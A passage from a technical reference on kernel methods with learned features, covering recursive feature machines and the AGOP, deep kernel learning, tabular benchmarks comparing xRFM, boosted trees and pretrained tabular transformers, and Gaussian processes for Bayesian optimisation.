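| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d^0.5 | d |

The reweighted kernel gains a factor of √d over networks on a full staircase and loses the same factor on the other two targets. In the experiments, it usually beat fully connected networks and at worst roughly matched them, even though Zhu and colleagues tuned the networks' width, depth, batch size and learning rate.

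The theorem assumes uniformly random inputs and a target that depends on a few individual coordinates. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a version with the full AGOP can learn targets that depend on a few unknown directions. When they rotated the inputs at random, that version learned the staircase, but it needed more examples and about 40 rounds instead of 10. They report that new examples in each round were essential in their experiments on hierarchical targets.

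The standard RFM can learn parities even though it reuses one training set. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) ran it for five rounds with a Gaussian kernel on parities of 2, 3 and 4 out of 50 inputs, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples respectively. It found the right inputs each time. There are 19,600 possible parities of three inputs, so by the earlier bound a fixed kernel with 5,000 examples would on average leave at least 74% of the variance unexplained.

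### Modular arithmetic without a network

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with modulus 61 the sum of 40 and 30 is 9. Neural networks trained on some of these sums often show grokking, or delayed generalisation. They fit every training example early on but get almost every test example wrong, then reach near-perfect test accuracy much later. Some researchers took this as a sign that abilities can emerge suddenly in neural networks.

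Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that a kernel RFM behaves the same way. They coded each number as a string of 60 zeros and a single 1, so each pair had 122 inputs, and used the same kernel and power as in the worked example. The model fitted the training data exactly in every round, but for about the first eight rounds test accuracy stayed near zero and test error hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. This happened for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

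Training error was zero throughout, so it cannot explain the jump. The feature matrix, however, changed steadily from the start. For addition and subtraction, it developed circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around. This pattern suits the task because adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

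To test whether this structure was sufficient, they transformed the inputs with a random block-circulant matrix. An ordinary Gaussian kernel then learned modular addition and multiplication with no further feature learning, and did better than the RFM. A fixed kernel can therefore solve the task if someone builds in the symmetry, which the RFM finds from the labels.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer on half of all pairs and found circulant patterns in the first-layer weights. Transforming a network's inputs with a random circulant matrix greatly sped up training. With 17.5% of pairs, the network reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas on the original inputs it had not done so after 3,000 passes.

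A theorem suggests why the pattern works. With suitable circulant features, a quadratic kernel trained on all pairs carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which earlier studies had found in trained networks. The algorithm represents each number as a set of waves. Multiplying the waves adds their phases, and therefore adds the numbers. The proof uses all the data and a separate feature matrix for each possible answer, so it does not fully cover the RFM, which learns one matrix from part of the data.

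### Whether the AGOP explains trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that neural networks learn features through the AGOP. Their neural feature ansatz is that, in a trained network, a layer with weight matrix W has WᵀW proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to the layer's inputs, or to some power of it. Since zᵀWᵀWz measures how strongly the layer responds to the direction z, this would mean that each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the network's output.

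The correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97 in the first layer on four tasks with photographs of celebrities, such as detecting smiles or neckties. For networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. In these tests, the first layer's weights started near zero and the starting weights were subtracted before the comparison, which made a match more likely. In the networks that learned modular arithmetic, the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96.

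The AGOP can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 91% accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 4 points when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, but by 27 points, to just above chance, when they replaced the eyes instead.

Several later results count against the ansatz as a general law. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that it holds exactly for networks of L linear layers if the layers start out balanced, but with the power 1/L, so the right power depends on depth. For ReLU networks they gave a simple counterexample. The function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) needs two hidden units, and for these WᵀW is the identity matrix. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the AGOP is

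¼ [2, 1; 1, 2].

Its off-diagonal entries are positive because both units are active together on a quarter of the inputs, so no power of the matrix is proportional to the identity. The counterexample works only if the network has no spare units, since adding a third unit with an output weight of zero can restore the match.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative from the condition that training has converged. Let h be the input to a layer, ℓ the loss on an example and λ the strength of weight decay. At convergence the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

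WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

They call this the features at convergence theorem, or FACT. It holds exactly for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, whatever the depth and activation function. The AGOP has no such guarantee. In a network trained on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with almost every input equal to (1, 1, 0, 0), the AGOP's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for FACT. The AGOP averages over the data, so it emphasises x₁ and x₂, which are almost always the only inputs that affect the output, whereas the weights emphasise x₃ and x₄ because x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient.

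Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed this dataset to make the AGOP and FACT disagree, and they argue that the two usually resemble each other. FACT is also limited because it requires weight decay and correlates poorly with the weights for most of training. It therefore describes the trained network better than it describes how features develop.

They also built an RFM that uses FACT instead of the AGOP. Its accuracy averaged 85.2% over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.1% for the usual RFM and 83.7% for a Laplace kernel without feature learning. The RFM's success therefore doesn't depend on the AGOP being exactly what networks compute. Learning features improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points on these datasets, far less than on parities.

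*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found that in ReLU networks the relevant directions held 83 to 90% of the AGOP's total size but only 29 to 50% of the squared weights. This rules out simple proportionality between the two in those networks, but the paper did not test other powers, such as the square root.

The evidence supports the AGOP as a good guide to which directions a network's early layers emphasise. The case for it as a causal explanation is much weaker, because gradient descent never computes the AGOP, and a match after training could be a by-product of convergence. The proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues cover only special cases, such as a single training example or outer layers with fixed random weights. Mallinar and colleagues came closest to a causal test. They found that adding a penalty on the size of the AGOP made networks grok where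 training without any penalty failed, but weight decay had the same effect.

The RFM learns only one linear transformation of the raw inputs. This is comparable to the first layer of a deep network, but the network's later layers also build new features from those of the layer before.

### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning replaces the linear transformation with a neural network g. The kernel is

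k(g(x), g(x′)),

where k is usually a Gaussian kernel. Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues gave the method its name in 2016. Training adjusts the network's weights together with the length scales and noise level, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. The aim is to combine a network's learned features with a GP's error bars. Computing them takes only one pass through the network, whereas a Bayesian neural network has to average over many sets of weights.

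The marginal likelihood includes a complexity penalty, so users hoped it would prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed that it often does not. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 data points, deep kernel learning produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly. An ordinary network of the same depth overfitted less, and a plain Gaussian kernel fitted the data smoothly.

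Their explanation starts from the overall scale of the kernel, s, which users almost always tune. Let sA be the covariance matrix of the targets, including noise. The log marginal likelihood is then

−yᵀA⁻¹y/(2s) − (n/2) log s − ½ log det A + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀA⁻¹y/n. At that value the first term, which measures the fit to the data, equals −n/2 regardless of the rest of the kernel, so two tuned kernels can differ only in the other terms. Ober and colleagues argue that the main way to improve these is to shrink det A by making the training points highly correlated. In the one-dimensional example, the learned kernel gave almost every pair of points a correlation close to 1.

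Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best s itself depends on the fit. Substituting it back gives

−(n/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y/n) − ½ log det A + constant,

so a kernel that explains the targets badly still scores worse. If only the determinant mattered, an ordinary Gaussian kernel would always end up with an enormous length scale, and in practice it does not.

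The algebra in the response is correct, but overfitting is still possible. A flexible enough network can map each training input to a number proportional to its target. The targets are then a linear function of the network's output g(x), which a kernel with a long length scale fits almost perfectly. Both terms of the log marginal likelihood improve, although the network has learned nothing about inputs between the training points. A single length scale cannot do this because it stretches all distances equally. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit and that training needs care.

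On larger problems, Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches mattered more than the marginal likelihood. On a dataset of building energy use, training on all the data at once gave a log marginal likelihood of 3.01 per data point, while small batches gave a lower bound of 1.21 on the same quantity. But small batches generally gave better test results across their five regression datasets. In predicting age from photographs of faces, increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43 and slightly improved the average error, but made the error bars much less reliable.

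Starting from a pretrained network also helps. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, deep kernel learning from scratch reached 63% accuracy, while an ordinary network reached 79%. With pretraining, it matched the network's accuracy and assigned better probabilities to the labels. Ober and colleagues also had some success averaging over many sets of network weights, which largely eliminated the overfitting on the one-dimensional problem. Wilson and colleagues suggest freezing the pretrained network, or maximising the probability of some of the targets given the rest.

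### Deep kernel machines

Deep kernel machines, which Laurence Aitchison and colleagues developed from the infinite-width theory, have no network weights. In the NNGP recursion described earlier, each layer's kernel matrix is a fixed function F of the matrix before it. A deep kernel machine instead learns the matrices G₁, …, G_L. Its objective is the log marginal likelihood of the labels under a GP with kernel matrix G_L, minus a penalty for each layer. The penalty for layer l is a constant ν times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from a Gaussian with covariance F(Gₗ₋₁) to one with covariance Gₗ.

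If ν is very large, every matrix follows the recursion and the model becomes the fixed NNGP kernel. With a smaller ν, fitting the labels can move the matrices away from the recursion, so that images of the same class become more similar from layer to layer. The model therefore learns features, even though it never computes them explicitly.

*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) adapted the method to images, using inducing points to avoid matrices with a row for every training image. It reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100, where the ten-layer Myrtle kernel scored 65.3%. Milsom and colleagues reached their 94.5% on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the learned matrices during training and making several other changes. This is 3.3 points above the best fixed kernel, but the kernels have different architectures, so learned features may not explain the whole gain. The 2023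 paper has no ImageNet results because the method still lacked the low-precision arithmetic and memory savings that such a large dataset would require.

### Adaptive kernels from infinitely wide networks

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that infinitely wide networks that learn features are kernel machines, like lazy networks, but their kernel depends on the training data. The paper derives one such kernel for Bayesian networks and another for networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay. On benchmark datasets, these adaptive kernels had lower test loss than lazy kernels.

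A short calculation shows how a network that learns features can still be a kernel predictor. Suppose training minimises ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖². When it has converged, the gradient is zero, so

λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ),

where the gradients are now with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by aᴸ, which implies w·∇f(x) = L·f(x). Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x) gives

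f(x) = (1/λL) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) Θ(xᵢ, x),

where Θ is the network's tangent kernel at the end of training. This is exactly kernel ridge regression with kernel Θ and ridge λL.

The calculation works at any width, but finding Θ for a finite network requires training that network first. In the infinite-width limit, the final kernel is deterministic, and Lauditi and colleagues give equations for computing it numerically without training a network.

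### Whether these are still kernel methods

All of these methods produce a weighted sum of kernel values. The calculation above shows that an ordinary ReLU network trained with weight decay does too, so this form alone cannot distinguish kernel methods from neural networks. In *Adaptive Kernel Methods*, Dózsa, Angino and colleagues (2026) use the term "kernel method" broadly, to include methods in which trainable parameters define the space of possible solutions and are optimised together with the weights. Deep kernel learning is a kernel method by this definition.

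Fitting a fixed kernel is a convex problem with a single solution, a practical advantage that methods can lose when they learn features. The RFM keeps this advantage within each round, but nothing guarantees that the rounds will converge, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues had to stop their version early when learning parities because it became unstable. Deep kernel learning loses convexity altogether, and Ober and colleagues found that different random starts led to quite different fits.

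The GP variance formula also becomes less trustworthy when the kernel learns features. It treats the kernel as known in advance, so it leaves out uncertainty about features learned from the same labels. This uncertainty is usually small when the kernel has one or two tuned settings, but with thousands of network weights, leaving it out can make the error bars far too narrow.

The RFM is still a kernel method in a useful sense. It adds only a d by d matrix, which users can inspect, and given that matrix they know the inductive bias of the final fit as precisely as for any fixed kernel. Deep kernel learning is closer to a neural network with a GP as its last layer, and it needs much the same protection against overfitting as other networks.

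## Tabular benchmarks: kernels, boosted trees and pretrained transformers

Many prediction problems come as tables, with one row per example and columns that mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. For years the standard method for tables was gradient-boosted decision trees, in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether age is above 65, and predicts one value for each path through the tests. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Deep networks did not consistently match boosted trees on tables until about 2025.

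### Why single columns matter

Beaglehole and colleagues cite a hypothesis that Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2022 to explain why trees did so well. Each column of a table usually means something by itself, and trees build their predictions from functions of single columns. Ordinary networks and the usual kernels don't favor single columns in this way. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are rotation-invariant, so replacing age and income with two rotated mixtures of them would not change their predictions. The same rotation would turn a tree's single cut at age 65 into a diagonal line that takes many cuts to approximate. A fully connected network starts from random weights that treat all directions alike, so it also has to use some of its data to learn that the original columns matter.

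### How xRFM works

xRFM, which Beaglehole and colleagues released in August 2025, adapts the recursive feature machine (RFM) to tables. Its kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^p)^(q/p) / L^q), with 0 < q ≤ p ≤ 2,

where L is the length scale, and p and q are tuned. With p = 2 the kernel is rotation-invariant. With p = q = 1 it is a product of Laplace kernels, one per column. Take L = 1 and two rows that differ by 1 in a single column. This product gives them a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.37. If they instead differ by 0.71 in each of two columns, the straight-line distance is the same, but the similarity is only exp(−1.41) = 0.24. The kernel therefore counts rows as more alike when they disagree in fewer columns. xRFM can also use only the diagonal of the AGOP, which rescales the columns without mixing them.

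To handle large datasets, xRFM first divides the data with a tree:

1. Fit a kernel regression to a random sample of the rows.
2. Compute its AGOP and take the top eigenvector v, the direction along which the predictions change most.
3. Split the data at the median of v·x.
4. Repeat on each half until no group has more than 60,000 examples.
5. Train a separate RFM on each of these groups, called leaves.

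A million examples need five rounds of splitting, which produce 32 leaves of 31,250 examples each. Because leaf size is capped, the time spent on the leaves grows in proportion to n. Finding the medians at every level raises the total to order n log n. To make a prediction, xRFM follows the splits down to one leaf and uses only the examples there.

The tree also lets xRFM learn different features for different parts of the data. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with a target that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. xRFM splits on x₀ first, then finds the three relevant inputs in each half. A single RFM would identify all seven inputs as relevant without separating the two cases.

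It is less clear how much the choice of direction matters. On seven large regression datasets, splitting along the AGOP direction gave a slightly lower average error than splitting along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Nearly all of the difference came from a dataset of New York taxi tips, where the error was 0.53 with the AGOP direction and 0.63 with the other.

### The 2025 results on TALENT

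TALENT is a collection of 300 datasets, 100 for regression and 200 for classification. Each has at least five input columns and between 500 and 100,000 training examples. Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods, and it came first on regression and third on classification.

The table shows part of the regression results. The error on each dataset is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the targets, so always predicting the mean target scores about 1. The averages across datasets are geometric means, with a small constant added so that datasets with tiny errors do not dominate.

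| Method | Type | Average error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | kernel with learned features | 0.311 | 4.7 |
| TabPFN-v2 | pretrained transformer | 0.323 | 6.6 |
| RealMLP | fully connected network with improved training | 0.329 | 8.2 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 0.336 | 7.8 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 0.355 | 10.6 |
| Kernel ridge regression | fixed Laplace kernel | 0.373 | 12.3 |
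| Plain network | fully connected | 0.418 | 15.2 |

xRFM's error was 17% lower than that of kernel ridge regression with a Laplace kernel. Some of this gain may come from the wider choice of kernels instead of the learned features. Even the fixed kernel did better than a plain network, so the weakness of fixed kernels on images does not carry over to tables of this size.

The tree had almost no part in these results. The paper lists only seven TALENT datasets large enough to need a split, all of them classification tasks, so the regression result seems to come from a single leaf model per dataset. A separate set of 17 datasets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples tests the tree better. On these, xRFM ranked first on regression and second on classification, but it was compared only with boosted trees and networks trained from scratch, not with pretrained transformers.

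TabPFN-v2 was also at a disadvantage on the larger TALENT datasets, because the benchmark's code limited it to 10,000 examples to avoid running out of memory. But it needed no tuning, whereas xRFM was tuned over about 100 settings per dataset.

### TabArena and Elo ratings

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark with a continually updated public leaderboard. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Most of the others were duplicates, did not come from a real prediction task, or had some other defect. Only 39 of TALENT's 300 datasets met their criteria.

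The benchmark can test a method with its default settings, with tuned settings, or as an ensemble that averages several tuned versions. In the first results, the best deep networks matched or beat boosted trees when both were tuned and ensembled, and pretrained transformers did best on small datasets.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system that originated in chess. If one method's rating is D points above another's, the system expects it to win a fraction

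1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their comparisons, where winning means having the lower error on the same data split. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins to one. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained transformer, uses default settings, while the other methods in this table are tuned and ensembled.

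| Method | All 51 datasets | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| RealMLP | 1,476 | 1,670 | 1,464 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 |
| xRFM | 1,336 | 1,495 | 1,322 |

In August 2025, Beaglehole and colleagues placed xRFM among the top three methods for regression on a reduced version of TabArena. By October 2026 it was 32nd on regression and 41st overall, mainly because of new pretrained transformers. It is still level with the best boosted trees on regression, since the difference of about 25 points is well within the margin of error. Much of that strength comes from tuning and ensembling, and with default settings its regression rating is only 1,161.

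Elo ratings measure how often a method wins, but not by how much. The leaderboard therefore also reports how much lower the best method's error on each dataset is than the rated method's, averaged over datasets. For regression, this figure is 9.7% for xRFM and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular, so Kumo-Tabular's 900-point Elo lead corresponds to a difference in error of roughly 9%. By this measure, xRFM is slightly ahead of CatBoost (10.2%) and LightGBM (10.6%).

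xRFM did less well on TabArena than on TALENT. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that TabArena's stronger competitors and different tuning procedure may be responsible. The choice of datasets does not explain the difference, because xRFM was still the best regression method under TALENT's procedure on the datasets the two benchmarks share. TabArena also scores classification by measures that depend on a method's confidence, including log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Kernel ridge regression fits labels coded as numbers instead of probabilities, so adjusting its outputs afterwards might improve its score.

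A newer version of the leaderboard, from 16 November 2026, has 109 entries. The company Neuralk-AI describes it in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on its own pretrained transformers. A new version of the transformer LimiX-2 leads with 1,998 points, followed by Kumo-Tabular with 1,971. The report gives no rating for xRFM.

xRFM is the only method on the October leaderboard that fits a kernel regression. The leaderboard has no GP, no support vector machine and no plain kernel ridge regression, so it can't show how a well-tuned fixed kernel would rank.

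### How a tabular foundation model works

Kumo-Tabular, LimiX-2 and TabPFN are tabular foundation models, transformers that predict on a new table without any further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced the approach with the first TabPFN. Most of these models learn from synthetic tables:

1. Generate a random table. The usual recipe is a structural causal model, a random network of variables in which each one is a noisy random function of others. Some of the variables become columns and one becomes the target.
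2. Hide the targets of some rows, and have the transformer predict them from the labelled rows.
3. Adjust the transformer's weights to give the hidden targets a higher probability.
4. Repeat for millions of tables.

To use the finished model on a real problem, the user supplies the labelled rows as context together with the new rows, and the weights stay fixed. For regression, the model usually outputs a whole distribution, for example as 999 quantiles, so it also provides error bars.

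The connection with GPs comes from the training objective. Let φ stand for the process that generated a table, such as one particular causal model with its functions and noise. The predictions with the lowest possible average loss are

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the set of labelled rows. This is Bayesian prediction. It averages over all the processes that the generator can produce, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. If the generator always drew its functions from one GP with a fixed kernel and noise level, the integral would give exactly the GP posterior. A perfectly trained transformer would then output the GP's mean and variance without solving a linear system.

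GPs and tabular foundation models therefore both condition a prior on the data. A GP user expresses the prior as a kernel and computes predictions with exact formulas. The developer of a foundation model expresses it as a program that generates tables, and the transformer learns to approximate the resulting predictions. A program can include preferences that no single GP has, such as cuts on single columns, categories, and functions that ignore most inputs. It can also vary the noise level, so the error bars can depend on the targets, unlike those of a GP with fixed hyperparameters.

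Changing the generator has an effect similar to changing a kernel. Cheng and colleagues retrained TabICLv2 with the same architecture but a new generator. For regression, one change was to stop distorting the targets after generating them, which keeps the functions smoother. The new generator raised the model's regression rating on TabArena from 1,688 to 1,916, and changes to the architecture then raised it to 2,024. On classification, the new generator added only 12 points and the architecture changes added 64.

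Cheng and colleagues' one-time pretraining took about 3,000 GPU hours. Prediction on a table with n rows and m columns takes time of order n² + nm², because attention compares rows with one another. For large tables, this time grows quadratically with the number of rows, as it does for conjugate gradients with a full kernel matrix. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reports the same growth above 128,000 rows in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which describes a model for tables of up to a million rows.

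### What these models compute

An attention layer compares each row with the others and averages information according to their similarity, much as a kernel method does. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, proved that attention layers can carry out GP regression. Their construction starts with a prediction of u = 0 for every row and repeats the update

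u(x) ← (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(yᵢ − u(xᵢ)),

where η is a step size and σ² the noise variance. Each layer does one step, using attention scores equal to the kernel values. The updates stop changing u when it equals the kernel ridge regression prediction. Running the same updates with the kernel values k(xᵢ, x*) in place of the targets, where x* is the new row, gives the amount to subtract from k(x*, x*) to obtain the variance.

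The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, but the rate can be very slow. At a condition number of 1,000, reducing the slowest-shrinking part of the error to 1% would take about 2,300 steps, even with the best constant step size. Recent TabPFN models have between 12 and 24 attention layers. If they used this method, they would recover only the parts of the solution with large eigenvalues, so they probably do something more efficient or less exact.

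Kang and colleagues also explain why a model must normalise its attention scores to work on tables larger than those it was trained on. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix grows with the number of rows, so a step size that works for a small table can make the updates diverge on a big one. In an example with Sacramento house prices, a pretrained transformer closely matched the mean and the 5% and 95% quantiles of a GP, except in areas with no sales nearby.

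The proof shows what a transformer could compute. To see what trained models do, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined seven, including four released tabular foundation models, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They gave each model samples from sine waves and used linear regression to predict the frequency from its internal activations. The regression explained at least 95% of the variance in frequency for all seven models. Frequency is relevant because any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is determined by the weight it gives each frequency. GP users normally choose those weights by marginal likelihood.

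The models also use this information. Sharma and colleagues tested a small transformer trained only on decision trees, which contain no waves. They copied 16 frequency-related directions, out of the 192 in its activations, from one input table to another. This produced 68% of the effect of copying everything, compared with 6% for 16 random directions.

They also trained a decoder that turns the activations of a small model pretrained on GP data into an explicit kernel. GP regression with this kernel was about as accurate as deep kernel learning and took about a two-hundredth of the time. They did this for data with a clear frequency structure and did not extract a kernel from any of the released models, so it remains unknown whether a single kernel could summarise what those models do on a typical table.

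Other work from 2026, by Marin Biloš and colleagues, looked at the last step of the prediction. According to Sharma and colleagues, it found that TabPFN-v2, TabICLv2 and a third model, Mitra, predict by similarity. In some of them the prediction is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by attention. This resembles a kernel smoother,

f(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

which averages the targets directly instead of solving a linear system for the weights. Because the transformer computes its similarities from the whole table, they can differ from one dataset to the next, as they do in an RFM.

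A learned prior can also miss some patterns. Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on artificial tables of 2,000 rows. In one test, the target was the parity of eight binary columns, with 5% of the labels flipped. Three models, including both of Neuralk-AI's own, reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, and a fourth, TabFM, reached 93.8%. Kumo-Tabular scored 67.4%, and the rest did worse, although several of them rank near the top of TabArena. In another test, where the label was the sign of sin(50x), Neuralk-AI's larger open model scored 91.7%, while TabICLv2 did no better than guessing.

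### New groups and very large tables

TabArena splits its data at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. But in practice, a hospital may want predictions for patients at a new site, or a bank for next year's loans. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers such cases. Its 142 datasets have between about 100 and a million training rows. Some have temporal splits, where the test rows come later than the training rows. Others have grouped splits, where all rows from one source, such as a hospital, are in either the training set or the test set.

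The first results, from June 2026, compared three tabular foundation models with eight other methods. At least one foundation model was clearly the best on half of the datasets and tied for best on another 20%. The foundation models did best on small tables with random splits. They did worse than tuned networks and boosted trees on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

They also trailed on temporal data and on tables with many columns, but these tables were often very large. When Purucker and colleagues added TabPFN-3 and analysed all the properties together, only size and grouped splits had a significant effect. Two of the three original foundation models could not run on the largest tables and were given a default random forest's score there, which exaggerated the deficit. But TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which could run on them, also fell far behind. Several members of the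 team help develop TabPFN, TabICLv2 or RealMLP, so they were partly judging their own models.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reported in September 2026 that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and ensembled networks still led on grouped, temporal and very large data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other methods on grouped and temporal data. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models each row's group membership, which the benchmark's standard procedure does not allow.

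By October, the BeyondArena leaderboard in Cheng and colleagues' report had 41 entries. A default XGBoost has a rating of 1,000 on this leaderboard, so its ratings are not comparable with those on TabArena. Kumo-Tabular led with 1,498 on regression and 1,405 on classification. RealMLP, tuned and ensembled, was the best method without pretraining, with 1,274 and 1,206, and CatBoost had 1,182 and 1,169. Pretrained models led the best conventional ones by much less than on TabArena, where Kumo-Tabular is more than 700 points ahead of RealMLP on regression.

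None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is a kernel method or a GP, so the benchmark provides no evidence on how well these methods predict for new groups. The main evidence on kernels for very large tables is still xRFM's 2025 result on datasets of up to 500,000 examples.

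## Small scientific datasets and Bayesian optimisation

Engineers and physical scientists still use GPs widely, although the main tabular benchmarks omit GPs. One training example may require a crash simulation, a chemical synthesis or a week of laboratory work, so datasets often have only tens or hundreds of examples. At that size, solving the GP's linear system takes very little computation. Many physical quantities also vary smoothly with their inputs, as the standard kernels assume, and the GP's error bars help researchers choose the next experiment.

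### Putting physics and symmetry into the prior

An engineer who has an approximate formula g(x) can use it as the prior mean instead of zero. The GP then models only the difference between the measurements and the formula. Far from the data, its predictions return to g(x), which is usually a much better guess than zero.

Symmetry goes into the kernel. Suppose a device has two identical parts with settings a and b, and swapping the settings doesn't change the output. The kernel

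½[k((a, b), (c, d)) + k((a, b), (d, c))],

where k is a standard kernel such as the Gaussian, gives nonzero probability only to functions with this symmetry. One measurement at (1, 3) then gives the same information about (3, 1). With four identical parts, each measurement covers up to 24 arrangements.

### One step of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation looks for the input with the highest output in as few experiments as possible. It fits a model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. An acquisition function then scores how useful an experiment at each input would be. The method runs the experiment with the highest score, then repeats the process.

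The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, which dates from the 1970s. Let b be the best result so far, and let the GP predict a mean m and a standard deviation s at x. The improvement is f(x) − b if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its average over the GP's Gaussian prediction is

EI(x) = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − b)/s.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Expected improvement rises with both m and s, so it favours inputs whose predicted values are high or uncertain.

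The two-point example from the start of this reference had results of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Suppose the experimenter may choose any x from 0 to 5. The best result so far is b = 1.

| x | Prediction | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.87 ± 0.29 | 0.064 |
| 1.85 | 0.78 ± 0.71 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.17 ± 0.99 | 0.111 |
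| 5 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.083 |

The maximum is near x = 1.85, so the next experiment goes there. The predicted mean is lower than at x = 1, but the uncertainty is more than twice as large. Even x = 5, about which the GP has no information, scores higher than repeating the best experiment. (Because the measurements are noisy, the best result may be partly luck, and some programs use the highest predicted mean as b instead.)

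### GPs against TabPFN on engineering problems

The most thorough recent comparison is *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, August 2026). They ran 3,170 simulations comparing GPs with TabPFN 2.0 and 2.5, two of the pretrained transformers for tables. The nine regression problems have 4 to 80 input variables, and the training sets have either 5 or 20 examples per variable, for a total of 20 to 1,600. Each problem had two noise levels, and each setting had ten repeats and 5,000 test points.

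They fitted GPs with the default settings of two programs, the widely used GPyTorch and their own GP+. They also tried GP+ with a power-exponential kernel, which replaces the squared differences in the Gaussian kernel with |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^p and tunes p between 1 and 2. The table gives the median error with 20 examples per input and low noise, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1.

| Problem (inputs) | GP+, Gaussian | GP+, power-exponential | TabPFN 2.0 | TabPFN 2.5 | GPyTorch |
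|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling (4) | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.205 | 0.346 | 0.261 |
| Borehole (8) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Wing Weight (10) | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Ackley (20) | 0.248 | 0.258 | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
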